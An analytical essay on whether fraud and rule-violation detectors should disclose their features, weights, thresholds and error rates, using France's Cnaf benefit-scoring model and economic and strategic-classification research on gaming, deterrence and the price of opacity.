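# Publishing detection methods or keeping their parameters secret when evaluators face adversaries

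## What a detection system consists of and what can be disclosed

Detection systems search large numbers of people, organisations or AI models for the few that have probably broken a rule. Tax offices use them to find false returns, and scientific conferences use them to find machine-written reviews. Anyone or anything the system checks is a subject, and a subject that has broken the rule is a violator. The evaluator, who runs the system, has to decide how much of it to disclose. The same disclosure that helps honest subjects understand and contest how the evaluator judges them can also help violators escape detection.

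The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), which heads France's family-benefit offices, has tried both secrecy and disclosure. The offices pay 13.8 million households a month, largely based on what those households declare about their income, work and family. Since the 2010s Cnaf has assigned claimants a monthly risk score to help staff decide which files to check. In 2022 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, asked for the source code and Cnaf refused. A trade-union memo, CGT Finances' *Algorithme CNAF*, quotes Cnaf's reason, which was that fraudsters who knew the criteria could create fraudulent files to fit them. In January 2026 Cnaf published the code of a new version online, including every variable and its weight, along with a press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

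One position, which Cnaf took in 2022, is that the evaluator should hide the parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights and cut-offs) because violators will exploit them. Another is that the evaluator should reveal the rule, because subjects who have to guess it respond in ways that make the detector less accurate. A third, familiar from cryptography, is to publish the method and hide only a key, a randomly drawn secret that the evaluator can replace without redesigning the method.

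These positions sometimes concern different parts of "the algorithm". In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) object to treating disclosure as a yes-or-no question. They point out that any policy involves choices about what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds.

### The parts of a detector

A detector starts from a definition of the conduct sought. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines it as an overpayment that totals at least 600 euros and runs for at least six months. This covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and staff classed only 7% of the score-based checks of 2024 as fraud. Claimants who know the definition know that a check is not an accusation, and critics can ask whether the target is the right one. In its *Application instituting proceedings* (2024),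 which opened a challenge before France's highest administrative court, La Quadrature du Net stressed that the score does not single out fraud. Violators gain little from disclosure because, as Cofone and Strandburg observe in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), subjects cannot alter the evaluator's choice of what to predict, so the evaluator should generally disclose it. The numbers in the definition are a partial exception, because a fraudster content with 500 euros can learn from them that Cnaf did not build the model to find such cases.

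A detection system also has features, the measured facts from which the evaluator computes a score. Cnaf uses 17 features for the period before income declarations came pre-filled with employers' data (a change made in March 2025 in most of the country) and 11 for the period after. They include the household's income relative to the minimum wage, the presence of a child over 19, and how often the household has moved on or off the minimum-income benefit in two years. Cnaf left out nationality, sex, address, and behaviour such as how often a claimant logs in or telephones. Critics want the list so they can see what it includes and leaves out, and it also shows honest claimants which declarations need care.

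How much the list helps a violator depends on the feature. Disclosing a feature does not help violators if they cannot change it or would lose more by changing it than they would gain. They could instead falsify the record behind a feature, but Cofone and Strandburg think this is rarely practical when the data come from a third party. Pre-filled income comes from a third party, but claimants may correct the amounts, so Cnaf made the corrections a feature too.

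The scoring rule turns features into a number. Cnaf's is a logistic regression, which adds up the weights that apply to a file and converts the sum into a probability. If p is the probability that the file contains a long and large overpayment, x₁ to xₖ are the features and b₁ to bₖ their weights, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Cnaf lists the weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio, e^b, is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds p / (1 − p). The ratio is 0.3 if a legal guardian manages the file. At the other end, it is 2.9 if the claimant corrected their pre-filled income downwards by more than 150 euros a month on average in at least two quarterly declarations and no specialist unit reviewed the change. A file that would otherwise have a 10% probability goes to about 24% with those unreviewed corrections and to about 3% with a guardian.

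A violator who knows the weights and cut-points can make use of the fact that corrections averaging 140 euros a month, or a large correction in a single quarter, leave the score unchanged. Without them, the same person would know only that corrections matter. Much of Cofone and Strandburg's case rests on this difference. They argue that a subject needs to know how the features combine to game a detector, and that lenders already disclose what they look at while keeping the exact weights secret. They add that even a public rule is hard to exploit if it is complicated, because the subject must change many features together. That argument is persuasive for a benefit claimant working by hand, but less so for a subject who can run the published code thousands of times to search for the easiest change.

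Critics also need the weights, because a list of features doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers a claimant's chance of a check. In its *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a later filing in the same case, La Quadrature du Net argues that using a legally protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination, because it raises the claimant's chance of a check. Cnaf replies that it needs the same facts to calculate what people are owed.

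The threshold is the score at or above which the evaluator flags a subject. Rayid Ghani, a data scientist who has worked with American police departments, describes a very simple system in which an officer with more than three uses of force in 90 days has to meet a supervisor. Officers can keep their own count, so one with two incidents in the past 80 days may take extra care for ten days, until the count falls back to zero. Some departments complained to Ghani that this made their systems easy to game. Disclosing the threshold also lets conscientious officers know where they stand and outsiders ask why the number is three.

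Cnaf staff work from a list in descending order of score, with no fixed threshold for a check. They check almost all of the top 1%, according to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature du Net. The effective cut-off therefore depends on the number of staff and on everybody else's scores. A claimant can compute a score from the published code and still not know whether it is high enough to trigger a check.

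Some detectors also contain a key or hidden test items. For example, an exam board draws this year's questions from a larger bank, and a company can mark its AI model's text with a statistical pattern that only the holder of a secret number can find. Cnaf's scoring rule has no such part, but its yearly audit uses something similar. Staff check 6,000 files drawn at random, whatever their score, so claimants cannot predict whether theirs will be checked. Disclosing a key in use barely helps honest subjects, and critics need it only to verify particular results. But it may give a violator the last piece of information needed to evade detection, until the evaluator draws a new key.

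### Error rates and what follows a flag

A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest subjects it flags, and its miss rate is the share of violators it does not flag. Suppose honest subjects' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and violators' scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. If the detector flags any score of 2 or higher, it flags about 2.3% of honest subjects, those who score at least two standard deviations above their mean. It misses the 15.9% of violators who score more than one standard deviation below theirs.

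Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At a threshold of 2.5, the false positive rate drops to 0.6% and the miss rate rises to 30.9%; at 1.5, both are 6.7%. To lower both, the evaluator needs features that separate the two groups better.

Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged subject is guilty, which also depends on how common violators are. If 100 subjects in 10,000 are violators, a threshold of 2 will flag about 84 of them and about 225 honest subjects, so nearly three in four flagged subjects are honest. This proportion may be the most useful thing the evaluator could disclose to an honest subject facing an accusation.

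Cofone and Strandburg put error rates and the distribution of outcomes across social groups first among the things evaluators should have to publish because, they argue, disclosing them raises no legitimate concern about gaming. This seems right for evasion, since a violator who knows that the detector misses 15.9% of violators still does not know what to change. But publishing a high miss rate, such as 80%, could weaken deterrence, because people who had hesitated to cheat might reasonably decide to go ahead.

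There is also a practical obstacle, because measuring the miss rate requires checking subjects the detector did not flag, and many evaluators never do. Cnaf can measure it because it audits files at random. Of the 12,000 files from 2022 and 2023 in these audits, 18% contained an overpayment of the kind sought. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an evaluator's lack of such figures is itself a reason to doubt the system.

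The last part is the procedure after a flag. At Cnaf the score does not open a check by itself. Cnaf explains that staff also weigh other information, including the route of the day's round for home visits. La Quadrature du Net argues that the score decides anyway, citing the near-exhaustive checking of the top 1%. It could make this argument only because it had seen how staff use the list. Honest claimants gain most from knowing this part, since it determines what they must produce and how they can object. But procedures can also contain numbers that fraudsters can exploit. From March 2026 at least 24 months must pass between two score-based checks of the same claimant, so a fraudster who has just passed one knows that the score will not lead to another for two years, though a data mismatch or the random audit still could.

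### Gaming, improvement and careless violators

People who learn a rule and change their behaviour in response are not always gaming it. Cofone and Strandburg start from Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky's definition of gaming as a change in behaviour that shifts an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is supposed to measure. School districts working with Ghani feared that teachers would inflate maths grades to make their pupils look less likely to drop out. That would be gaming, because the pupils would be no more likely to graduate. A borrower who starts paying on time after hearing that lenders reward it is not gaming, because they have become a better borrower, whatever their motive.

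In the numerical example, gaming lowers a violator's score from 3 to 1.9, and the detector misses someone it would have caught. If the same person improves instead, their score no longer comes from the violators' distribution. The evaluator sees a lower score in both cases, so evidence that subjects reacted to a disclosure does not by itself show that the disclosure did harm. Someone also has to check whether the subjects' conduct changed.

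Some cases fit neither description well. The police officer who holds back for ten days uses less force during that time, which Ghani grants is a benefit, even if the habit defeats the purpose of the warning system in the long run. Similarly, an honest subject who scores 2.1 might change some harmless habit to get below 2. That technically meets Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, but Cofone and Strandburg do not count it as socially undesirable gaming, because the detector now classifies that person correctly.

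The harm from disclosure also depends on who the violators are. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who thought most criminals were not very bright and therefore easy to catch, but warned that the most dangerous terrorists would use whatever information they had. Careless violators do not read technical annexes, and many of Cnaf's have probably not noticed that they are violators. Cnaf's commentary on the variables includes the risk that a claimant forgets to declare a partner's return to work. A published list of risk factors could help such people avoid mistakes, but a determined fraudster can use it to work out how to avoid detection. Cnaf has some protection against determined fraudsters that other evaluators may lack, because a separate national unit pursues high-stakes fraud and the scoring code does not show how that unit picks its targets.

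### To whom, and when

An evaluator can disclose information to the public, to individual subjects, or only to auditors (regulators, courts and vetted examiners). It can tell subjects their own scores without telling them the rule. Americans can learn their credit scores without seeing the formula, whereas the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, keeps secret both its formula for selecting audits and each taxpayer's score, as Cofone and Strandburg note. Information given to one audience can also reach another. Cnaf gave its ethics committee a statistical study of which groups are over-represented among the highest scores. Some of the associations suing Cnaf had seats on that committee, and the study became evidence in the case. La Quadrature du Net maintains that Cnaf had never marked it confidential.

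The timing of disclosure also matters. Disclosing a rule before use lets critics object before it harms anyone, but gives violators the longest time to prepare. Disclosure during use lets subjects contest decisions while they still matter. Disclosure after the evaluator has retired a rule lets outsiders examine past decisions at a lower risk, but only to the extent that the next rule differs from the old one. In December 2022, the French commission on access to administrative documents found that Cnaf could release earlier versions of its model in full. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf released only partial code for its 2010 and 2014 models in March 2023, withholding some variables from the 2014 model because they might still be in the model then in force.

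On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the model it was putting into service. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending in court the secrecy of the model it had just replaced. The earlier reason for withholding variables is hard to apply to the replaced model, since anyone can now look up which variables the current model uses.

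## The argument that disclosure helps those being detected

Cnaf's reason for secrecy in 2022, that fraudsters would build files to fit the criteria, is a common one. The FBI gives a similar reason for not discussing its cell-site simulators, which are devices for tracking mobile phones. Bradley Morrison, who headed the bureau's tracking technology unit, stated in an affidavit that discussing them in court could help criminals and foreign powers develop countermeasures. Cofone and Strandburg collect many statements of this kind from police forces, tax authorities, lenders and insurers, and complain that the people who make them rarely spell out the costs and benefits. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

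1. Disclosure tells subjects something useful that they did not already know.
2. Violators can change what the detector measures for less than they gain by escaping it.
3. The change leaves their conduct as it was.
4. The evaluator cannot cheaply restore the detector's accuracy.
5. The harm from the lost accuracy is greater than the benefit of disclosure.

If all five hold, the evaluator should keep the information secret. If any is false, the risk of gaming is not enough to justify secrecy.

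In the numerical example from the previous section, the detector flags scores of 2 or higher and misses 15.9% of violators. If the evaluator publishes that threshold, and each violator can lower their score by up to 1.5 by changing some measured feature, those who would have scored between 2 and 3.5 will avoid detection. The detector will then flag only those who would have scored 3.5 or higher, and its miss rate will rise to 69.1%.

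### What violators learn and what they can do with it

The example attributes the whole increase in the miss rate to disclosure, which is fair only if violators would otherwise have left their scores unchanged. Someone who knows that a lower score is safer could lower theirs by the full 1.5 as a precaution. If every violator did that, the miss rate would already be 69.1% and publishing the threshold would not raise it. Cofone and Strandburg make the related point that some features are so obviously relevant that subjects will assume they count. An evaluator who asks for a fact on a form also more or less reveals that it matters.

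Still, a violator who has to guess will often not try. Cofone and Strandburg note that subjects who are unsure whether a change will work have to discount its benefit by the chance of success. Suppose that escaping a check is worth 1,000 euros to a violator and changing the feature costs 300. The change is worthwhile only if it has more than a 30% chance of working. A violator with a score of 2.4 who puts that chance at 20% will not make the change, but will do so on learning that the threshold is 2. Publication can also discourage violators. One with a score of 4.2 learns that even the full reduction would not be enough, and may decide to stop.

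How much people lose by changing their behavior matters as much as whether they know what a detector looks for. One of Cofone and Strandburg's examples is a model that treats a last-minute plane ticket, bought with cash, as a sign of drug smuggling. A courier who learns this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card and go on smuggling. But cash leaves less of a trail, and late booking may reflect how the trade works. If so, giving them up could be worse for the courier than risking a search. Whether disclosure would ruin this detector therefore depends on facts about smuggling that the evaluator may not have.

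Cofone and Strandburg assess the worry about gaming by three factors, which are how closely the proxy (the measurable stand-in for what the evaluator really wants to know) tracks its target, how easily subjects can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. By this test, the worry is justified for the location of a drink-driving checkpoint. A checkpoint covers one road, so whether someone passes through it is a poor indicator of whether they are driving drunk. A drunk driver who knows where it is can take another road with little effort, and the police then miss someone they should have stopped.

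The worry fails the test in another of their examples, in which a software company is choosing whom to hire. If the company ranks applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, anyone who hears of it can subscribe. If it uses grades in software engineering courses, applicants can raise their grades by learning the material, which is what the company wants, or by faking a transcript, which the university can expose. The company loses nothing by announcing that it looks at grades, and may get better applicants.

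A proxy that has tracked its target closely may not continue to do so. Cofone and Strandburg concede this in a footnote about a gang's hangout. Presence there may be an excellent sign of involvement in drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching, because it can then meet somewhere else. Showing that a detector was accurate while it was secret therefore doesn't establish that it is safe to publish. In the numerical example, the gap of three standard deviations between honest subjects and violators might come entirely from violators who didn't know what the detector measured.

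Cofone and Strandburg excuse honest subjects who trick a detector into classifying them correctly, and they also excuse some offenders. Suppose a parole board wants to keep violent prisoners in prison but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who is unlikely to be violent hides a drug addiction and gets a lower score, so the board releases them. This is a fair criticism of the model but a weaker argument for disclosure, because a violent prisoner can also hide an addiction, and the board cannot know which of the two it has released.

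Cofone and Strandburg conclude that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations. They reach this conclusion by working through hypothetical cases, many of them about loans, jobs and parole. Applicants for loans and jobs want the evaluator to assess them, and much of the data comes from records they don't control. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that two tactics are rarely useful outside law enforcement: avoiding a check altogether, and flooding the evaluator with false alarms, as when a drug ring sends many innocent travellers who fit the profile. But fraud and cheating detection resemble law enforcement here, since violators want to go unnoticed. The three factors are a good guide to which disclosures are dangerous, but the conclusion that few are dangerous applies less readily to detection. Field studies are needed to find out how often people game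 detectors in practice.

### What it costs to restore accuracy

The evaluator in the numerical example can respond by lowering the published threshold from 2 to 0.5. Violators can still take 1.5 off their scores, but only those who started below 2 can get under the new threshold, so the miss rate returns to 15.9%. If honest subjects leave their scores alone, however, the detector flags about 3,050 of the 9,900, or 30.9% instead of 2.3%. If they can also take 1.5 off and do so when it helps, the false positive rate returns to 2.3%, but about 2,800 of them have had to change something to avoid suspicion.

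In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) call this burden the "cost of strategy". Strategic classification is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result, and the cost of strategy is the effort that qualified people spend on such changes. In one of their examples, everyone has a feature between 1 and 100, and those at 50 or above deserve acceptance. Raising the feature by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. If the evaluator announces a threshold of 52, an unqualified person at 49 gains nothing by trying to reach it, because the effort of rising three points equals the full value of acceptance. The classifier makes no mistakes, but qualified people at 50 and 51 have to spend effort to reach 52.

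So the evaluator can sometimes restore accuracy completely, though doing so harms honest subjects near the threshold. This works when honest subjects and violators can change the feature about equally easily. It works much less well when violators can change it more easily, for example because professional fraudsters have practice that ordinary claimants lack. The detector then becomes less able to tell the groups apart, and no choice of threshold can restore the lost accuracy.

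The other remedy is a better proxy, such as the software company's switch from magazine subscriptions to grades. Cofone and Strandburg think that a duty to disclose would push evaluators towards better proxies, whereas secrecy lets them keep poor ones. They also point out that the threat of gaming is most real for poor proxies, so an evaluator with a bad detector has a convenient excuse for hiding it. This seems right where better measurements exist at a reasonable price. But requiring a tax office to publish its formula, for example, cannot improve its data if it has only the taxpayer's own figures.

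People who apply rules by hand have an advantage over algorithms because they can adapt as they go. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits. An algorithm gives the same score to the same inputs until somebody changes it, and when violators find a weakness, it affects every decision the algorithm makes.

In the example, publishing the threshold lets 53 more violators escape for every 10,000 subjects. Whether that is too many depends on what they did and on the harm secrecy does to everyone else, including the risk that no outsider notices a faulty or discriminatory rule. Cofone and Strandburg warn against leaving this judgement to the evaluator, who may give too little weight to that harm and may have embarrassing choices to hide. They accept that warnings about gaming can be sincere, but they would give them little weight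 unless gaming is plausible, and even then they think disclosure may be worth the lost accuracy.

### Secret checks and deterrence

The argument so far has assumed a fixed number of violators, but disclosure could also create new ones. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, argues that if the Internal Revenue Service concentrates its audits on people who meet publicly known criteria, everyone else will cheat more because they know they are safe. These people don't need to disguise anything to avoid detection.

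Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied when it is better to tell people where the checks will be. His answer depends on how much people gain from breaking the rules. Suppose the police can cover 2 miles of a 10-mile road, and the fine for speeding is 100. If the police keep their positions secret, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a 20% chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 20 per mile. A driver who gains 10 per mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, while one who gains 50 will speed everywhere.

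If the police announce their positions, both drivers obey on the 2 patrolled miles, where the fine is certain, and speed on the other 8. For the driver who gains 10, the announcement has made things much worse. For the driver who gains 50 it has made them better, since 2 miles of obedience are better than none. In general, with G patrols, Z miles, a fine of K and a gain of V per mile, announcing is better when

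K × G / Z < V < K

and secrecy is better when V is below K × G / Z. If V is above K, neither policy has any effect.

The police can also announce a stretch of road longer than they can cover and hide their positions within it. If they announce 3 miles, the chance of a fine on each mile is two in three and the expected fine is 67, which is still enough to deter the driver who gains 50. The table shows the number of miles on which each driver obeys the limit.

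| Gain per mile from speeding | Secret positions | Announced positions | Secret positions within an announced 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the road has only the first two kinds of driver, full secrecy produces more obedience than the 3-mile announcement when more than 30% of drivers gain 10. To use this result, an evaluator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how much its subjects gain from breaking the rule.

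Police have announced which stretch of road they will patrol without giving their exact positions. The working-paper version of Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) mentions that the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it was targeting drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80 over the July 4 weekend of 2004. In a related result, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. In both cases, spreading a small force evenly can leave the threat too weak to deter offenders.

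Secrecy works best for an agency that already checks often enough to make cheating not worth the risk, contrary to the intuition that an agency with few inspectors has the most to gain from it. If checks are rare and penalties are small, people with a lot to gain will break the rule whether or not they know where the inspectors are. Such an agency may do better to promise to check for the most harmful violations.

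The working paper also applies the model to tax, where deterring fraud can conflict with raising revenue. Suppose a return has 10 items with 50 in tax due on each, and the authority can audit 2 of them. The penalty for a false item is 100, including the unpaid tax. If the authority keeps its choice secret, the expected penalty per item is 20, less than the 50 in tax, so the taxpayer cheats on all 10 and pays 200 in penalties on average. If it announces the 2 items, the taxpayer reports only those 2 honestly and pays 100 in tax. An agency that keeps the penalties it collects may therefore prefer secrecy even when it leads to more fraud.

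The drivers in Lazear's model know how many patrols there are, how long the road is and how large the fine is, so they can work out the 20% chance. The police hide only where they will be today, which they can change tomorrow. Hiding a detector's weights is different, because the weights stay the same for months or years and a violator who discovers them once can exploit them repeatedly. The model supports unpredictable checks, and it supports secret parameters only to the extent that those parameters make checks unpredictable.

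### Hidden weights

The economic argument closest to the case for hiding parameters concerns performance pay. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) asks when an employer should leave workers uncertain about how much each part of their job will count. One of its motivating examples is the magazine *U.S. News*, which publishes the weights it uses to rank law schools. Law schools have raised their scores by cutting the number of full-time students, which lifts the median test score, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

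In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and the employer wants a reasonable amount of effort on both. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer publishes equal weights, the worker puts all their effort into the easier task. Paying more for the harder task would require knowing which one it is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because a worker can pick the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to measured performance, no set of published contracts can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

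The alternative is to toss a coin. The employer announces two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and chooses between them at random after the worker has done the work. A worker who has neglected one task now risks a low payment. If they dislike risk, they will protect themselves by spreading their effort. In the simplest version, the employer pays only for the task that the coin selects, and the difference in effort between the two tasks is

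ln(λ) / (r × β)

as long as the worker does some of each. Here λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, r measures the worker's dislike of risk, and β is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task is 20% more costly and β is 1. A worker with r = 1 puts about 29% of their effort into the harder task, and one with r = 4 puts in about 45%. With equal published weights, both would put in nothing.

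The uncertainty has a price, because workers who dislike risk will want higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better for the employer if any of these conditions holds:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy (and the measurement errors on the two are not perfectly correlated).
- The worker does not dislike risk enough for the coin toss to change their behaviour.
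- The employer's wish for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task.

If the employer cares enough about balance, hidden weights also provably outperform disclosed ones in three situations. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, so a little uncertainty is enough to produce balance. In the second, the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are precise. In the third, errors in measuring the two tasks are either very small or nearly the same for both. This third condition matters because rewarding both tasks evenly averages out separate errors, a benefit the employer gives up by using uneven weights.

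Much of this also applies to a detector that uses several features. A violator who knows the weights can alter the feature that lowers the score with the least effort and ignore the rest. Without the weights, the violator is safest altering all the features, which takes more effort and may take more than complying would. A hospital that doesn't know whether this year's inspection will focus on waiting times or infection rates has a reason to look after both.

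But these conditions are hard to meet in fraud detection. The benefit comes from people's dislike of risk, and those who choose to commit fraud may well dislike it less than average. The employer in the model also has to compensate the worker for the risk, because the worker can refuse the job. Benefit claimants and taxpayers usually cannot refuse, so an agency that hides its weights can leave honest people to bear the uncertainty at no cost to its own budget. The employer again hides a random choice between two formulas that the worker has seen. A fixed set of secret weights would have the same effect only until people worked them out.

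### Random decisions

Braverman and Garg examine another kind of uncertainty, in which the evaluator publishes everything but deliberately treats identical cases differently. They rule out secrecy as impractical because information leaks over time and people increasingly demand transparency. They show that a published rule with some randomness can be more accurate than any published rule without it.

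Their simplest example is easy to apply to detection. Half the subjects are honest and have clean records, and the other half are violators with suspicious ones. A violator gains 1 by escaping a flag and loses 0.5 by making a suspicious record look clean. If the evaluator promises to flag every suspicious record, every violator will make theirs look clean. All the records then look the same, so the evaluator will be right about only half of the subjects whatever it does.

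Now suppose the evaluator promises to flag only half of the suspicious records, chosen at random. A violator who does nothing escapes with probability 0.5, and one who cleans up their record escapes for certain. The violator gains 0.5 by cleaning up but spends 0.5 in effort, so they have no reason to do it. The evaluator flags half the violators and no honest subjects, and is right 75% of the time. The advantage shrinks as disguise gets easier. If cleaning up a record took only 0.2 in effort, the evaluator would have to let 80% of suspicious records go to remove the incentive, and would be right only 60% of the time.

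The evaluator has an incentive to break its promise. Once violators have left their records alone, it can see who they are and could be right every time by flagging them all. Violators who expect this will disguise themselves. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their single-feature model, whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the evaluator can do better still by breaking its promise after subjects have responded. The coin toss in Ederer and colleagues' model does not depend on a promise. They find the same behaviour when the employer makes no commitment in advance and picks the odds at the same time as the worker chooses how hard to work.

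The law may also be an obstacle, since it may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. A benefits office would probably struggle to explain to the public why it had identified a group of probable fraudsters and let half of them go. Braverman and Garg suggest that an evaluator could get some of the same benefit by restricting the information it receives, which makes the features noisier. That commitment would be easier to keep, because the evaluator can't break it by using information it never had. They give examples in which the extra noise improves accuracy, although it could only reduce accuracy if nobody were gaming the system.

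### Unknown odds

In all of these models, subjects know the odds. Lang and Wambach (2013), in *The fog of fraud*, make a case for hiding the odds as well. They note that most insurance companies publish little about how much fraud occurs or how much of it they detect. Earlier economic theory implied that this was a mistake, because an insurer that credibly announces thorough checks should deter false claims. Lang and Wambach show that silence can work better if claimants are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds as well as the risk itself.

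For example, suppose a false claim brings in 1,000 euros if it succeeds and costs the claimant 4,000 if the insurer discovers it. Cheating pays, on average, as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the insurer announces that it discovers 10% of false claims, the average gain is 500 euros, and a claimant who cares only about averages will cheat. Suppose instead that the insurer says nothing and the claimant believes the rate could be between 5% and 30%. A claimant who plans for the worst case will expect to lose 500 euros by cheating and will file an honest claim, even though the true rate is still 10%.

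Lang and Wambach add that keeping an investigation strategy secret can be the best policy when some insurers find it more expensive to investigate claims than others. Claimants then have good reason to be unsure how likely an investigation is, and an insurer that commits to a particular strategy removes that doubt. An insurer that checks very little has the most obvious reason to keep quiet. One that checks often enough to deter everyone could announce it and get the same result without relying on claimants' dislike of ambiguity.

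Some experimental evidence supports the idea that vagueness deters. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* describes an experiment in which people lied less when they saw only the minimum or maximum fine than when they had more exact information. The paper offers two explanations: people may dislike the ambiguity, as Lang and Wambach assume, or they may overestimate the fines. If the second explanation is right, the effect should fade once enough people have paid a fine and told others the amount.

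Evidence about company accounts suggests that disclosure can help auditors instead. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* reports on research by Chez Sealy and colleagues into how audit strategies affect managers' decisions to commit or conceal fraud. It suggests that auditors may be able to prevent fraud by signalling how they plan to conduct a strategic audit, without adding costly procedures. A manager who learns that the auditor has anticipated a particular trick has less reason to try it. An insurer with few investigators has no such deterrent to disclose, and may be better off keeping claimants uncertain.

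## The argument that hiding the rule costs the evaluator accuracy

Secrecy keeps information from honest subjects as well as from violators. Honest subjects may have to do something to get a fair result, such as correcting a record or keeping better receipts. If they don't know how much is enough, some will do too little and the evaluator will misjudge them. Computer scientists have turned this observation into a mathematical argument that publishing a rule can make it more accurate.

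The argument comes from strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2015). Most of this research is motivated by loans and admissions, where subjects want a score high enough to reach the threshold. In detection, avoiding a flag is the equivalent of passing.

### Rules that anticipate the response

In Hardt and colleagues' model the evaluator moves first, by publishing a rule f. A subject with features x can then change them to u at a cost c(x, u), and picks the u that maximises

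f(u) − c(x, u)

where f(u) is 1 if u passes and −1 if it fails. Passing instead of failing is therefore worth 2, and subjects will spend up to 2 to achieve it. The evaluator wants to make as many correct decisions as possible after subjects have made their changes. A robust rule takes those changes into account in advance, like the threshold that Braverman and Garg raise from 50 to 52.

Robust rules are easy to find only under strong assumptions. Hardt and colleagues assume "separable" costs, which in effect reduce all the features to a single scale, and the best rule is then a threshold on that scale. Ravi Sundaram and colleagues object in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) that this assumption looks unrealistic, because it implies that for any two sets of features, subjects can change at least one into the other at no cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative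 Prediction* (2026) proves that without such an assumption, finding even a locally optimal rule is computationally hard in general.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that robust rules, even when they work, benefit the institution but harm the individuals it judges.

Hardt and colleagues assumed that subjects know the rule because, like Braverman and Garg, they doubted that secrecy would last. They added that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. This is a good reason to prepare for disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether an evaluator that can keep its rule secret should do so.

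### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider an evaluator that designs a robust rule for subjects who know it, and then keeps the rule secret. Each subject sees the features and results of m other people, uses them to form a guess f̂, and responds to the guess. The price of opacity is the evaluator's error in this situation minus its error when subjects know the rule:

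price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here err(f, g) is the share of subjects the evaluator misjudges when it uses rule f and they respond to rule g.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that everyone at 0 or above is qualified. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and people will put in up to two units to pass. The robust threshold is 2, because every qualified person can reach it and nobody else can. An evaluator that publishes this threshold makes no mistakes.

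Now suppose the evaluator keeps the threshold secret and everyone guesses 1.9. People who can reach 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9 and fail. People already between 1.9 and 2 think they are safe, do nothing, and fail too. The evaluator therefore rejects every qualified person between 0 and 2, who make up 47.7% of the population.

A guess of 2.1 does much less damage. People who can reach 2.1 do so and pass, though they go slightly further than they needed to. The only qualified people who fail are the 4.0% of the population between 0 and 0.1, who think the threshold is out of reach.

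By ordinary standards, 1.9 was a good guess, since it disagrees with the real rule only about the 0.6% of the population whose original scores lie between 1.9 and 2. But the robust rule makes people gather at the threshold, where a small error matters most. Ghalme and colleagues call the subjects whose results change in this way the enlargement set. A better guess that is still too low doesn't shrink this set. At 1.99, the evaluator would again reject 47.7%.

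Ghalme and colleagues simulated this case, giving each subject between 4 and 4,096 decisions to learn from. With very few decisions, the price of opacity was about 0.5, meaning nearly every qualified subject failed. It fell to about 0.3 at around 100 decisions and stayed there, even though subjects' guesses were almost perfect by then. This fits the arithmetic above, since a mix of guesses slightly too low and slightly too high gives an error between 4% and 48%.

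The members of the enlargement set all have something in common: they would have passed if they had known the rule. A subject who would fail under a known rule cannot afford any change that passes, so a wrong guess cannot rescue them. Secrecy can therefore only turn passes into failures. Whether this is bad for accuracy depends on who fails. If P is the share of all subjects who are qualified and fail because of a wrong guess, and Q is the share who are unqualified and fail for the same reason, then

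price of opacity = P − Q

Q counts people the evaluator would have wrongly passed under a known rule, so Q cannot be larger than err(f, f). Secrecy therefore makes the evaluator less accurate whenever P + Q, the size of the enlargement set, is more than twice err(f, f). For example, if an evaluator misjudges 5% of subjects under a published rule, secrecy that changes the results of more than 10% of subjects must make the evaluator less accurate.

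Secrecy can also improve accuracy. In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, where the scores came from two overlapping normal distributions, it did so no matter how many decisions subjects had seen.

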